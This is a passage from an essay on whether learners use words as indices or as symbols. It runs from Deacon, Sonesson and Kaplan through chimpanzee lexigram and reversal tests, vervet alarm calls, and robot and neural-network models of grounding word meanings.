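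Premise 5 is the most doubtful, because a sign can be a symbol without being related to other signs of its kind. Sonesson imagines agreeing with a friend that his wearing a certain shirt means he would like a lift home after the seminar. The shirt is a symbol in Peirce's sense, but it belongs to no system. Not wearing it does not even mean that he would rather walk. The white stick that blind people carry is a real example, because people without one are not signalling that they can see.

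Deacon could answer that people have to communicate to set up a convention, as the two friends did when they agreed in words about the shirt. An isolated symbol may therefore be possible only for someone who already has a language, and Sonesson himself asks whether people must learn symbols within systems before they can use them singly. But this would be a fact about how symbols arise, not part of their definition. The argument does not need premise 5. "Ball" is not a symbol for the robot as long as the robot relies only on co-occurrence. It could become one if the robot began to rely on relations between words, as Deacon proposes, or perhaps if it began to treat the name as something agreed, as Santoro and colleagues propose.

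The same word can also be an index for the robot and a symbol for the teacher, and a fluent speaker can use it either way. If someone on a playing field shouts "Ball!", a player may duck out of habit a moment before understanding the word as an English noun. Deacon treats icon, index and symbol as phases in interpreting a sign, so a fluent speaker can stop at an early phase when that is good enough, while the robot cannot go beyond the index phase.

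### Sign, connection and system

Sonesson objects that Deacon uses "symbol" to answer three separate questions: whether something is a sign at all, what connects it with its object, and whether it belongs to a system.

Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, Sonesson holds that a thing is a sign only if its user distinguishes it from its object. A child who pretends that a pebble is a piece of candy knows that it is a pebble, and a hunter who follows tracks does not mistake them for the animal. But someone who sees a branch sticking out from behind a wall just sees a partly hidden tree. The branch is connected with the tree as closely as the tracks are with the animal, but it is not a sign of the tree. For Sonesson, the important question about the vervet monkeys is whether they take the call to be anything more than a part of a situation that also contains a predator.

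Suppose a robot stores the sound "ball" in the same pattern as roundness and bounciness, and recalls the whole pattern when it detects any part. The sound is then another property of balls, like their shape. The robot would be using the word indexically, since it relies on co-occurrence. But on Sonesson's account, the word would not yet be a sign for the robot, and therefore not an index.

On the question of system, Sonesson finds Deacon closer to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure than to Peirce. Deacon criticizes Saussure for treating words as labels attached to things, but Saussure rejected that view himself and held that a word's value comes from its relations to the other words in the language. De Villiers finds the idea of system in Peirce, who did hold that a sign has meaning only in relation to other signs. But as Sonesson points out, Peirce held this about every sign, so it cannot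 distinguish symbols from icons and indices.

Deacon's later idea of double convention partly addresses the criticism, because it separates the form of a sign from the sign's connection with its object. But it does not separate that connection from membership in a system. For artificial agents, it is better to treat form, connection with an object, and membership in a system as three separate questions. A robot's word could be a true sign with no relations to other words, or it could have many such relations but no connection with anything outside the language.

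Cangelosi notes a related objection that Deacon should not use "reference" for relations between words. "Give" and "banana" are used together, but "give" does not refer to "banana". The distinction matters because if words referred to other words in the way they refer to things, Harnad's learner could get reference from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone.

### Cowley's objection and de Villiers's reply

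The linguist Stephen Cowley criticized Deacon on other grounds in 2002. As de Villiers reports, Cowley took Deacon to believe that the brain contains symbols in roughly the computational sense, internal tokens that stand for words and that the brain matches with what it hears. Such tokens would work independently of context and experience, whereas Cowley regards language as something people acquire and practice together. He also accused Deacon of using "symbol" both for words in the world and for supposed items in the head.

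De Villiers replies that Cowley has mixed up two senses of "symbol". Deacon uses "index" for the matching of a token with an object, so this matching cannot be his account of symbols. Deacon wrote in 1997 that it makes no sense to look for symbols in a particular place in the brain, because they are "relationships between tokens, not the tokens themselves". People learn these relationships from other speakers, and evolution has built no ready-made symbols into the brain.

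This refutes the charge that Deacon's symbols are innate items with fixed meanings, but it is less successful at explaining what they are. De Villiers concedes that "token", which Deacon sometimes uses, may be a poor choice, and that he does not claim to know exactly how the brain produces symbolic reference. So Deacon has described what a symbol user must be able to do, but not a mechanism that an engineer could copy.

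### Words such as "I" and "here"

Philosophers of language use "indexical" in a different sense, in which an *indexical expression* is a word such as "I", "here", "now" or "this", whose referent depends on who says it, where and when. "Ball" is not an indexical expression in this sense, even if a robot uses it only as an index.

The philosopher John Perry gave the best-known illustration in his 1979 paper *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realized that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and dealt with the sack only when he came to think "I am making a mess". No description can replace "I" here.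 Even "John Perry is making a mess" would not have stopped him if he had forgotten that he was John Perry.

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives*, which circulated from 1977 and appeared in print in 1989, provides the standard theory. Kaplan distinguishes two levels of meaning. The *content* of a sentence is what someone says with it on a particular occasion, and it is true or false depending on how the world is. The *character* is the rule that determines the content from the context:

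character: context → content

content: state of the world → true or false

The character of "I" is roughly "whoever is speaking". If Ana and Ben each say "I am hungry", the character is the same but the contents differ, because one is about Ana and the other about Ben. If Ben says to Ana "You are hungry", he expresses the same content as Ana did, through a different character. "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it in an ordinary conversation. Yet if Ana says it in the kitchen at noon, its content is that Ana is in the kitchen at noon, and she could have been elsewhere. Kaplan's distinction also helps with Perry's case. "John Perry is making a mess" and "I am making a mess" have the same content when Perry says them, and their different characters account for the difference in what he does.

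"Ball" has a constant character, meaning it contributes the same content whoever says it. A robot learning the word can therefore ignore the speaker and the place and look for what is common to the scenes in which people say "ball". The same method fails with "I". If Ana is the only teacher, the robot will probably learn "I" as a name for Ana and say it when she comes in. If there are several teachers, the scenes have a person talking in common, and the robot may say "I" whenever it sees someone talk. To use the word correctly, the robot has to connect each utterance with its speaker, taking "I" to refer to Ana when Ana says it and to Ben when Ben says it, and say "I" only to refer to itself. "Here" is just as hard to learn this way, because people say it everywhere. A robot that hears "come here" from the next room has to work out where the speaker is. A robot can therefore name every ball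 correctly, and even fetch one on request, without being able to use "I" or "here".

Perry's problem can also arise for a robot. A robot might learn "Unit 7" as the name of a machine with a blue stripe without learning that it is that machine. When someone says "Unit 7 is blocking the door", it may look around for a blue stripe and stay where it is. However, a robot can signal something about itself without a word like "I", as a low-battery warning light does.

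The two uses of "indexical" are related. Sonesson distinguishes indices that rest on a known regularity, such as footprints, from indices that create the connection they use, such as a pointing finger. He puts "I", "here" and "now" in the second group. "Ball" as the robot uses it belongs in the first, because it depends on how often the word and the thing have occurred together. Saying "here" picks out a place even if nobody has said it there before.

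A robot's correct use of "I" would not show that its words had become symbols in Deacon's sense. An engineer could program the rule that "I" stands for the source of the voice, and the robot could follow it without relating "I" to any other word.

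## Tests that separate indexical from symbolic use

A learner can name things correctly whether it uses a word as an index or as a symbol, so an experimenter has to test the learner in a situation where co-occurrence does not help. Most such experiments come from research on animals and infants. "Symbol" still has its semiotic sense here.

### New words in old combinations

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Duane Rumbaugh taught chimpanzees to use *lexigrams*, arbitrary geometric figures on a keyboard. In an experiment they published in 1978, the chimpanzees used lexigrams to get food and drink from a vending machine. According to Cangelosi's *Modeling the evolution of communication*, the chimpanzees had to learn names for solid foods, such as bananas and oranges, and for drinks, such as Coke and milk. They also had to learn two verbs, "give" for solid foods and "pour"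 for drinks.

Only four of the eight possible pairs are correct, so a chimpanzee could memorize them. The experimenters therefore taught the animals new food names and observed which verb they chose. A chimpanzee that had only memorized pairs would have to guess, unless it also knew which verb goes with which class of food. Savage-Rumbaugh and Rumbaugh attributed symbolic associations only to the animals that chose correctly. Two of the chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, did so, and they are Deacon's main example of animals getting from indices to symbols.

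A chimpanzee might succeed in a simpler way, by connecting "pour" directly with liquids, just as the robot connects "ball" with round things. It would then choose "pour" for a new drink because the drink is liquid, without relating the verb to the drink's name. To rule this out, the experimenter has to show the learner the name alone.

Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and colleagues (1980), in *Reference*, tested for symbolic use with the categories "food" and "tool". Three chimpanzees learned to label three edible things as foods and three inedible things as tools. The researchers then showed them only the names of many other objects. The tests were blind, and only the first trial counted, so the animals could not learn the answers during testing. Sherman and Austin classified the names correctly, but the third chimpanzee, Lana, failed. Hixson (1998), in *Ape Language Research*, gives scores for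 ten foods and tools that Sherman and Austin had not learned to classify. Austin got all ten right and Sherman nine. Guessing between two labels would give nine or more right answers only about 1 percent of the time.

Lana's failure is informative because she seemed to use lexigrams well. She had learned to request things with what her trainers called stock sentences, such as "please machine give banana". But Hixson reports that she did not respond accurately when a person used the lexigrams to ask her for a banana. Sherman and Austin had learned single lexigrams instead of whole sentences, with separate training in requesting a thing, naming it and responding to its name. Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues concluded that an ape can use symbols much as people do without comprehending that the symbols represent anything. With only three animals, it is hard to say which difference in training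 mattered, or whether Lana would have failed even with the training Sherman and Austin received.

The psychologist Robert Epstein thought that conditioning could also explain Sherman and Austin's success. In *"Representation" in the Chimpanzee* (1982), he points out that months of training had paired the food lexigrams with food, so the lexigrams would make a chimpanzee salivate. During the classification training, the animal earned praise by choosing "food" for things that made it salivate and "tool" for things that did not. It could then classify a new name in the same way. Epstein's explanation also predicts that the animals would mistakenly classify as food any tools they had encountered together with food, such as a knife or a cutting board, and he notes that the researchers did report such errors.

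Epstein's account does not easily explain why Lana failed. Her food lexigrams had also been followed by food, so they should have made her salivate and helped her pass. The account also fits "food" and "tool" better than "give" and "pour", since the chimpanzees consumed everything that either verb applied to. Still, Epstein shows that a learner can extend a category to a new word without relating words to one another, as long as every word in the category produces the same response.

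A test with arbitrary classes would close this gap. The experimenter would assign foods at random to two classes, each with two verbs of its own. The learner would meet a new name with one verb, then choose between the other verb of that class and a verb from the other class. The foods in a class would have nothing in common except the verbs that go with their names, so neither liquidity nor salivation would help the learner choose. A learner that passed would be relying on relations between words. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the learner might have failed to learn these classes while knowing others.

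Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up lexigrams as an infant by watching his adoptive mother's lessons, took a much larger test of new combinations. Hixson describes how experimenters gave Kanzi and Alia, a two-year-old girl, 660 spoken requests that neither had heard before, such as "Take the snake outdoors". In most trials the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror, so could not give hints by looking or pointing. Kanzi carried out 72 percent of the requests correctly and Alia 66 percent.

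The total combines easy and hard requests. Someone who knows only the words "snake" and "outdoors" can guess what a request containing them means. "Make the doggie bite the snake" is harder, because the same words in another order would mean the opposite. A learner that only connects each word with a thing or an action could therefore get many of the 660 requests right, so performance on reversible requests is better evidence of understanding relations between words than the total is.

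### From object to word and back

Lana could ask for a banana but could not hand one over on request. Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues warn against inferring comprehension from appropriate use, in language-disabled children as well as in apes, because this gap between producing a word and responding to it is common. They mention Loulis, a young chimpanzee who learned his signs from other chimpanzees. At the time, nobody had tested whether he understood what the signs referred to.

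A reversal test measures whether a learner can close the gap without help. The experimenter trains the learner in one direction only, for example to choose a sign when shown an object, and then presents the sign and offers a choice of objects. Psychologists study this ability as part of *stimulus equivalence*. If A → B means that the learner chooses B when given A, equivalence includes two steps that nobody has trained:

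symmetry: from A → B to B → A

transitivity: from A → B and B → C to A → C

A child who has learned to point to a ball on hearing "ball", and to pick out the written word on seeing a ball, can usually also say "ball" on seeing one and match the spoken word to the written one. Dickins (2003), in *General Symbol Machines*, suggests that symmetry, the ability to go from word to object and from object to word, is the defining mark of symbolic representation.

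Rewarding correct answers can easily spoil such tests. Ally, a chimpanzee whom Roger Fouts and his colleagues studied in the 1970s, learned to fetch ten objects when he heard their English names. He then learned to make a hand sign for each name with the objects out of sight. Finally, the experimenters held up each object and asked for its sign. Ally eventually gave all ten, but Hixson points out that he was right at the first test session for only one of them, that some took up to 14 sessions, and that the experimenters rewarded correct answers. He could have learned which sign went with each object during the test itself, rather than connecting them through the spoken names. Researchers on stimulus equivalence avoid this problem by never rewarding answers in test trials.

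Most animals do badly without such help. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, a study of humans and macaques, reviews the earlier work. In one experiment, 20 baboons learned two pairs of shapes in a fixed order and got more than 80 percent correct. When the experimenters reversed the order, the baboons scored 54 percent, where guessing gives 50. They relearned the reversed pairs slightly faster if the pairs matched the old ones, so they had retained something from the original training. The chimpanzee Ai, famous for using numerals and signs for colors and objects, at first needed separate training in each direction.

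Animals may reverse an association without showing it in their behavior. To check this, *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* uses scans that track changes in blood flow to compare brain responses in 55 adults and four macaques. In the first experiment, people watched three short daily videos that paired pictures of objects with nonsense words. The word always came first in two of the four pairs, and the picture came first in the other two. In the scanner, 70 percent of the trials repeated the familiar pairs in the familiar order. The rest were split equally among wrong pairs in the familiar order, correct pairs in reversed order, and wrong pairs in reversed order.

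A learner that knows a pair should respond more strongly to a wrong partner than to the right one. If it knows the pair in both directions, it should also do this when the order is reversed. People responded more strongly to wrong partners in both orders, with no significant difference between the orders. The two macaques in this experiment needed about 960 further presentations of each pair before they responded more strongly to wrong partners, and then they did so only in the familiar order.

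The researchers worried that monkeys might find human speech hard to remember or might have no reason to pay attention to it. So in a second experiment they replaced the words with abstract shapes and let some of the pictures predict a larger reward. Three macaques learned the pairs within the first three days, but still in one direction only. Human participants also found the reversed pairs much more familiar than wrong pairs they had seen just as often.

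Four monkeys are a small sample, and the human participants had spent their lives using words in both directions. If people learn reversal from language, it can hardly explain how they learn language, so infants are an important case. In one study, babies of four to five months heard nonsense words such as "babagu", with a repeated first syllable, before a picture of a fish, and words such as "lotilo" before a lion. Their brain responses registered mismatched pairs even when the picture came first. In *Evidence for representation of symbolic associations and Negation logical operator*, Ekramnia and Dehaene report a similar result for four-month-olds who learned labels for objects. In *Is symmetry inference an essential component of language?*, Chartier and Rey consider the evidence for reversal in infants insufficient and think that its supposed absence in other animals should be re-examined.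 Some animals, including a well-trained sea lion and a beluga whale, do reverse pairs, but an animal that has practiced many pairs in both directions may have learned from that practice to reverse new ones.

Reversal can be trivial for a machine. If a robot stores the word "ball" and its sensor pattern for balls in a table, a programmer can make it look up either from the other. The robot would pass without relating "ball" to any other word. Reversal can also be bad reasoning. If lightning regularly precedes thunder, lightning is a reason to expect thunder, but thunder is not a reason to expect lightning next. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* therefore treats reversibility as necessary for a symbol but not sufficient. Failing the test shows that the learner can use the word in only one direction, like a robot that says "ball" but does nothing when it hears the word.

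### Absent things and alarm calls

Linguists call talk about absent things *displacement*. Hutchins and Johnson (2009), in *Modeling the Emergence of Language as an Embodied Collective Cognitive Activity*, regard escape from the local context as the main advantage of symbols over icons and indices. A test of displacement should specify who cannot perceive the object.

In *Symbolic Communication Between Two Chimpanzees* (1978), Savage-Rumbaugh reports that the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin could tell each other which of 11 foods was available when only one of them knew. In the procedure Hixson describes, Sherman saw the food and pressed its lexigram, which appeared on Austin's screen. Austin then pressed the same lexigram on his own keyboard, and both got the food. Austin could have done this by matching figures without thinking of food. But when the lexigram stood for a favorite food, the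 chimpanzee who saw it would grin and give food barks. He could also hand the experimenter a photograph of the right food.

The lexigram evidently brought the missing food to mind, or at least prepared the animal for it. An index can do that too, as when the rat in Deacon's example hears the bell and expects water before there is any. Sherman was naming food in front of him, so it was absent only for the listener.

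Kanzi comes closer to displacement as a speaker. His caretakers left particular foods at 17 named places in a 55-acre wood and encouraged him to show on the keyboard where he wanted to go. They also counted a word as part of his vocabulary only if his next action matched it nine times out of ten. After pressing "peaches", for instance, he had to choose peaches from several foods. This is good evidence that the word and the later choice were linked. But a request can be a habit triggered by hunger and rewarded with food. A remark about an absent thing would be stronger evidence if it brought the speaker no reward.

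Even a remark about an absent object would not prove that a machine had a symbol system. A robot could run its ball detector on yesterday's camera recordings and report "ball" when it found a match. It would be using the word about an absent thing, but it would need only its detector and a memory for sensor readings to do so. Still, a learner that uses a word only when its object is in view gives no evidence of using it as more than an index.

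The alarm calls of vervet monkeys are a hard case because the monkeys respond to them even when no predator is there. Vervets run up a tree at the leopard call, hide under one at the eagle call, and stand up and search the ground at the snake call. In field experiments published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded calls from loudspeakers. Adults looked around first and then usually responded in the way that suited the call. Infants responded poorly and adolescents did better, but not as well as adults, which suggests that the monkeys have to learn what the calls mean.

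Ribeiro, Loula and colleagues (2006), in *Symbols are not uniquely human*, argue that these calls are symbols. In their view, an index requires the sign and its object to occur together in space and time, but no predator is present during a playback. Since the monkey still responds in the right way, they conclude that the call must stand for a class of predators by a general rule, which makes it a symbol.

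They support the argument with a simulation of prey and predators in a virtual landscape. Some of the prey, the tutors, already know a call for each of three kinds of predator. The others, the apprentices, begin without any links between calls and sights. When an apprentice hears something and sees something at about the same time, the program strengthens the link between them. When one occurs without the other, the program weakens the link. With *s* as the strength of a link, between 0 and 1, and *m* as the strength of the strongest link that the same call has, the rules are:

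together: *s* increases by 0.1 × (1 − (*m* − *s*))

apart: *s* decreases by 0.1 × (*m* − *s*) + 0.01

For the strongest link, *m* − *s* is zero, so it gains 0.1 each time and loses only 0.01. Once the strongest link has reached 1, a competitor near 0 gains almost nothing and loses about 0.11. An apprentice may at first connect the leopard call with a tree that was in view by chance, but the link to whatever most often accompanies the call should eventually suppress the others. Apprentices learned the calls in 1,500 to 3,750 simulation steps with many tutors and in 3,000 to 5,250 with fewer.

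According to Ribeiro and colleagues, a call works as an index while the predator is in view and becomes a symbol when an experienced animal responds to the call alone. But the animal uses the same stored link in both situations, and the only difference is that one of the two inputs is missing. The point of learning an association is to respond when only half of it is present. Deacon's windsock is still an index for the traveler who cannot feel the wind. If responding in the object's absence were enough to make a sign a symbol, the rat that responds to the bell would be using a symbol as well.

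Ribeiro and colleagues could reply that a windsock moves because there is wind, whereas the loudspeaker plays the alarm call when there is no leopard. The leopard's absence makes the call misleading, but it doesn't make the call a symbol. Similarly, when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm and people leave the building, they are relying on the usual connection between alarms and fires, even though there is no fire this time.

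Ribeiro and colleagues have better support in Peirce's own definition, which they quote. A symbol is a sign because it is "used and understood as such, whether the habit is natural or conventional". In this broad sense, a learned habit is enough. Alarm calls may well qualify, but so may "ball" as the robot uses it. Meeting the definition therefore does not show whether a learner relates its words to one another. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that vervets have no grammar and do not combine their calls.

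*Integrating indexicals in simian semiotics* introduces a category for the calls between index and symbol, the "double indexical". Sievers and Gruber (2020), in *Can nonhuman primate signals be arbitrarily meaningful like human words?*, accept that each call has a definite meaning but leave open whether that meaning is arbitrary or conventional, as a word's is.

Vervets do no better on the other tests. As speakers they show no displacement, since adults give the calls only when there is a predator. They both produce the calls and respond to them, but this need not involve reversal. In an experiment, young macaques raised by mothers of another monkey species learned to respond to their adoptive mothers' calls but could not change their own, so the two abilities seem to develop separately. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves say that the playbacks do not show whether vervets know that they have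 symbols. They think that without playbacks, only a lie or a bluff could provide direct evidence, such as a leopard call from a monkey that has seen no leopard and wants the others to run.

### Breaking the link between word and object

Deacon claims that relations between words, not association alone, keep words from being forgotten, which suggests another test. The experimenter teaches a word, then repeatedly presents the word without the object and the object without the word. If the learner keeps using the word correctly, something other than continued pairing with the object must be sustaining that use.

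In the alarm-call simulation, apprentices can keep a call through long periods of weak correlation with the predator, even though they have no relations between calls. A call's strongest link gains ten times as much when the call and predator occur together as it loses when either occurs alone, so the apprentices forget slowly. Keeping a call despite weak correlation is therefore not enough to show symbolic use.

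Ribeiro and colleagues tested this robustness by adding noise. Apprentices still learned the right links when they misheard 80 percent of the tutors' calls. But they failed when they mistook only 10 percent of what they saw for predators, or when tutors had a 5 percent chance of calling without a predator. The program applied this 5 percent chance at every step, so over 3,000 steps a tutor would give about 150 false calls, whereas a few dozen real exchanges were enough for learning. Each false call could also strengthen a link with whatever the apprentice was looking at, so the apprentices settled on wrong meanings.

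Comparing two words would be a fairer test of Deacon's idea. The learner could learn both words from the same number of examples but use only one of them in combinations with other words. The experimenter would then separate both words from their objects to the same extent. If the learner remembered the word used in combinations for longer, its relations to other words would probably be the reason, and a slow rate of forgetting could not explain the difference.

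The experimenter should also vary the speaker. Adult vervets pay little attention to the alarm calls of infants, which call at falling leaves, but they still respond to other adults. An animal that ignores one unreliable caller has not forgotten the call, so a lack of response counts as a failure only if the learner also ignores callers it has reason to trust.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | How association alone could pass |
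|---|---|---|---|
| Extension to new words | The learner applies a category or rule beyond its training | It has memorized pairs or missed this category | All words in the category evoke the same response |
| Reversal | The link works from object to word and from word to object | The link works only as trained | The learner stores pairs without their order |
| Displacement | The word does not depend on what the speaker perceives now | There is no sign of use beyond the present scene | The word is a rewarded request or a response to stored sensor readings |
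| Breaking the link | Use outlasts regular co-occurrence | Use depends on co-occurrence, if the learner trusts the speaker | The learner forgets slowly or not at all |

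## Tying words to perception and action

An agent's words must be linked to something before any of these tests can begin. A camera or light sensor gives the agent only a stream of numbers, and two views of the same ball never produce exactly the same numbers. So the agent can't simply store a word with one set of readings and wait for those readings to recur.

### From sensor readings to a labeled category

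Vogt (2006), in *Language evolution and robotics*, divides symbol grounding into three steps. The agent senses an object and reduces the raw readings to a few useful numbers, finds a category for the object, and attaches a label to the category. Labeling is trivial if any sound will do, and hard only when several agents must agree on one.

In *The physical symbol grounding problem*, Vogt (2002) proposes replacing Harnad's problem with a practical one. He defines a symbol as a coupling between an agent's sensorimotor activity and its environment. The coupling joins a referent, a meaning (the agent's category) and a form (an arbitrary or conventional label). Such a symbol is grounded by definition, which leaves only the engineering question of how a robot acquires one. The definition doesn't require a label to be related to other labels, so Vogt's robots can have symbols where Deacon would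 see only indices.

The robots in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots* (Vogt, 2001) are small LEGO vehicles in an arena with four lamps at four different heights. Each robot has four light sensors, mounted at the same heights as the lamps. It turns on the spot and records the light, and every lamp it passes produces a peak in the readings. For each peak, the robot calculates one number per sensor:

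feature = this sensor's highest reading ÷ the highest reading of any sensor

If the four sensors peak at 200, 50, 20 and 0, the features are 1, 0.25, 0.1 and 0. From farther away the peaks might be 100, 25, 10 and 0, but the features would be the same. The robot can therefore recognize a lamp at various distances. It can do this largely because the engineer put the sensors at the heights of the lamps, so that a different sensor would respond most strongly to each lamp.

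To form categories without a teacher, the robots play *discrimination games*, which Steels devised. In each game, a robot considers several objects, one of which is the topic, and looks for a category that covers the topic and none of the others. The game succeeds if the robot finds one. Otherwise, it makes a new category, which may help in a later game.

The simplest version to follow is the one that Smith, in *Establishing Communication Systems without Explicit Meaning Transmission*, uses with simulated agents. Each sensor reports a value between 0 and 1, and at first the agent has a single category per sensor, covering the whole range. After a failed game, it picks a sensor at random and splits one of that sensor's ranges in half. Suppose an agent has only a brightness sensor, and has to tell a ball with a brightness of 0.9 from a cup with a brightness of 0.6:

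| Game | Category of the ball | Category of the cup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | Fails; the agent splits the range at 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | Fails; the agent splits the upper half at 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75–1 | 0.5–0.75 | Succeeds |

The agent can now attach "ball" to the range from 0.75 to 1, and will apply the word to a new ball with a brightness of 0.8, but also to a shoe with a brightness of 0.95. Only a game with both the ball and the shoe in view would reveal a problem, and the agent would then need two more splits, at 0.875 and 0.9375. Vogt points out that young children also apply their early words too broadly.

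After *n* splits, a range is 1/2ⁿ wide, so two objects that differ by at least that much can no longer share it. Seven splits are always enough for a difference of 0.01. The first split separates 0.49 from 0.51 but leaves 0.51 and 0.99 together. The boundaries depend on the halving rule and on which games fail, and they need not match any category that people have a word for. Two of Smith's agents, with five sensors each, learned to succeed in nearly every game in the same world, although their sets of categories were only 75 percent alike.

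Agents in the game also cannot combine categories, a limit that matters for language. In one of Smith's examples, an object shares one category with a second object and another category with a third, so no single category picks it out and the game fails. An agent that could combine the two categories, as Harnad's learner combines "horse" and "stripes", would succeed without making a new one, because only this object falls under both.

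Vogt's robots store typical points, or *prototypes*, instead of ranges, and assign each observation to the nearest one. When a robot uses a category successfully, it moves the prototype a little toward what it has just observed:

new prototype = old prototype + step × (observation − old prototype)

With a step size of 0.1, an observation of 0.8 moves a prototype from 0.9 to 0.89. When two of these robots named lamps to each other, a single lamp could fall under several categories because the robots saw it from different positions. They still mostly used one or two names for it, so the names varied less than the categories.

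In *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents*, the channels that an agent divides into categories can carry the commands to its left and right motors as well as sensory data, so a label could attach to a way of moving.

### Foragers that signal about mushrooms

Vogt admits that most robots in this research have no task for which their words matter. In 1998 Angelo Cangelosi and the psychologist Domenico Parisi simulated organisms that do have such a task, because they must eat. Cangelosi describes a population of 100 organisms, each controlled by its own small neural network and each living in a world of 20 by 20 cells with ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms. Ten binary digits describe a mushroom's appearance. Edible mushrooms look like 1111100000 and poisonous ones like 0000011111, in each case with one digit changed.

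An organism always perceives the direction of the nearest mushroom, but perceives its appearance only from a neighboring cell. It eats a mushroom by stepping on it, gaining energy if the mushroom is edible and losing energy if it is poisonous. At the end of each generation, the 20 organisms with the most energy have five offspring each. Each offspring inherits its parent's connection strengths, 10 percent of which are changed at random. The organisms don't learn during their lifetimes, so any link between a signal and a mushroom has to evolve.

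The networks also have three inputs for hearing a signal and three outputs for producing one, which allows eight signals. Cangelosi and Parisi compared three populations over 1,000 generations. The first had no signals. In the second, the researchers supplied the correct signal for every mushroom, 100 for edible and 010 for poisonous. In the third, a randomly chosen member of the population stood beside the forager, perceived the mushroom's appearance at any distance, and produced whatever signal its network gave.

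The population without signals ended with an average energy of just over 150. Both populations with signals ended above 250, and the evolved signals were eventually about as useful as the supplied ones. In one run, the organisms came to use mostly 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones. The other runs, ten in all, settled on different pairs.

The speakers gained nothing by speaking, since their signals affected only the listener's energy. Useful signals probably evolved anyway because a network must react differently to the two kinds of mushroom to eat well, and the same internal activity also drives its signals.

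Cangelosi classifies the result as signals rather than symbols, because each signal is linked separately to a kind of mushroom and the two signals have no relation to each other. His later foragers, which combine signals, were meant to supply such relations. The meaning of the signals is also unclear. An observer could translate 010 as "edible" or as "approach", and nothing the organisms do favors either translation, because their only reason to signal an edible mushroom is to get another organism to eat it.

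### Learning labels on top of a vision model

The foragers' mushrooms are strings of ten digits, but later models learned from real images. In the best-known example, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang, Orhan and colleagues trained a neural network on video and transcripts of the speech around one child. The 61 hours of video came from a camera he wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to give similar vectors to a video frame and to the words that accompanied it. When the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

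Vong and Lake's 2025 follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of video from three children. Networks trained on any one child's recordings could learn links between words and objects, so the original result did not depend on one particular child or network. These models show how much can be learned purely from which words and sights occur together.

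*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) examines which categories a new word can attach to when the agent already has a way of representing images. The learners receive nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", with a few example photographs for each. They process each photograph only as a vector produced by DINOv2, a vision model that was trained beforehand on a large collection of images and stays unchanged throughout. The simplest learner averages the vectors of a word's examples into a prototype, then names a new photograph by finding the nearest prototype.

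Vera counts a label as grounded if the learner can name new images with it, find an image when given the label, and reject images that none of its labels fit. Controls must also rule out trivial explanations for the result.

With five examples each of frogs, horses and ships, the learner named 59 of 60 new photographs correctly, and with ten examples it named all 60. Vera then made the words harder by letting one word refer to two kinds of thing. The naming test offered three words, while the search test offered ten images, with wrong answers chosen because they looked similar.

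| What the word covers | Correct when naming an image | Correct when finding an image |
|---|---|---|
| One category | 94% | 47% |
| Two similar categories | 85% | 31% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% | 27% |
| Two very different categories | 53% | 30% |

Naming gets worse as the things a word covers look less alike. The 53 percent in the last row is still well above the 33 percent that guessing would give, though Vera describes it as approaching chance. Averaging is not the main cause of the decline, because a learner that stored every example individually did no better at naming, although it did better at finding images by 3 to 7 percentage points. The two columns differ too much in difficulty to compare directly, but they show that near-perfect naming does not guarantee that a learner can use the same word well to find images.

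A further experiment separated the effect of visual similarity from that of similarity in kind. Vera measured how far apart the categories in each of 100 pairs were in the vision model and in WordNet's hierarchy of kinds. Learners named pairs correctly about 88 percent of the time when the categories looked alike and 82 percent when they looked different, whether or not they were related in kind. So a learner that sees a whale and a shark as similar will easily learn one word for both, even though only the whale is a mammal.

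The controls mostly came out as expected. Naming accuracy fell to 30 percent when Vera replaced the image vectors with random ones, and to zero when each category's vectors were swapped for another's, because the learner then made the same mistake every time. One run with random labels gave a suspiciously high 55 percent, but the average over 100 reshufflings was 34 percent, about what guessing would give. The learner never accepted an unfamiliar image as an example of a known word, but it also rejected 30 percent of the images it should have named.

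Most of this success depends on the vision model. Before the learner hears any words, two frog images are on average 0.70 apart in the model's vectors and two horse images 0.57, while images from different categories are about 0.90 apart. In Vogt's terms, the vision model has done the sensing and most of the categorizing, so the learner only has to match each word to a cluster. Separate learners trained on different examples agreed unanimously on 93 percent of test images without exchanging any signals, and feedback from one another raised this only to 98 percent. Vera therefore claims grounding for the labels but not for the vision model. Its learners cannot change that model, whereas an agent in a discrimination game can make a new distinction when it needs one.

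Vera's first two criteria correspond to naming and the reversal test. The fourth is a requirement on the experiment, not on the learner. None of the criteria requires the learner to relate its words to one another or use them for absent things, and Vera presents them only as a first layer of grounding.

### What a category adds to co-occurrence

A defender of these agents could say that they use words as more than indices, because their words attach to categories rather than to particular sights. The agent applies "ball" to balls it has never encountered, and it can misapply the word, as with the bright shoe.

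But an index can be general too. A smoke alarm responds to any smoke, including smoke from kinds of fire its makers never imagined, and it can respond wrongly to steam. Deacon's traveler likewise reads a windsock without having seen one before. In every system described so far, the agent gets from the word to the thing through a regular connection between them. The category determines which things the connection covers but doesn't change what kind of connection it is.

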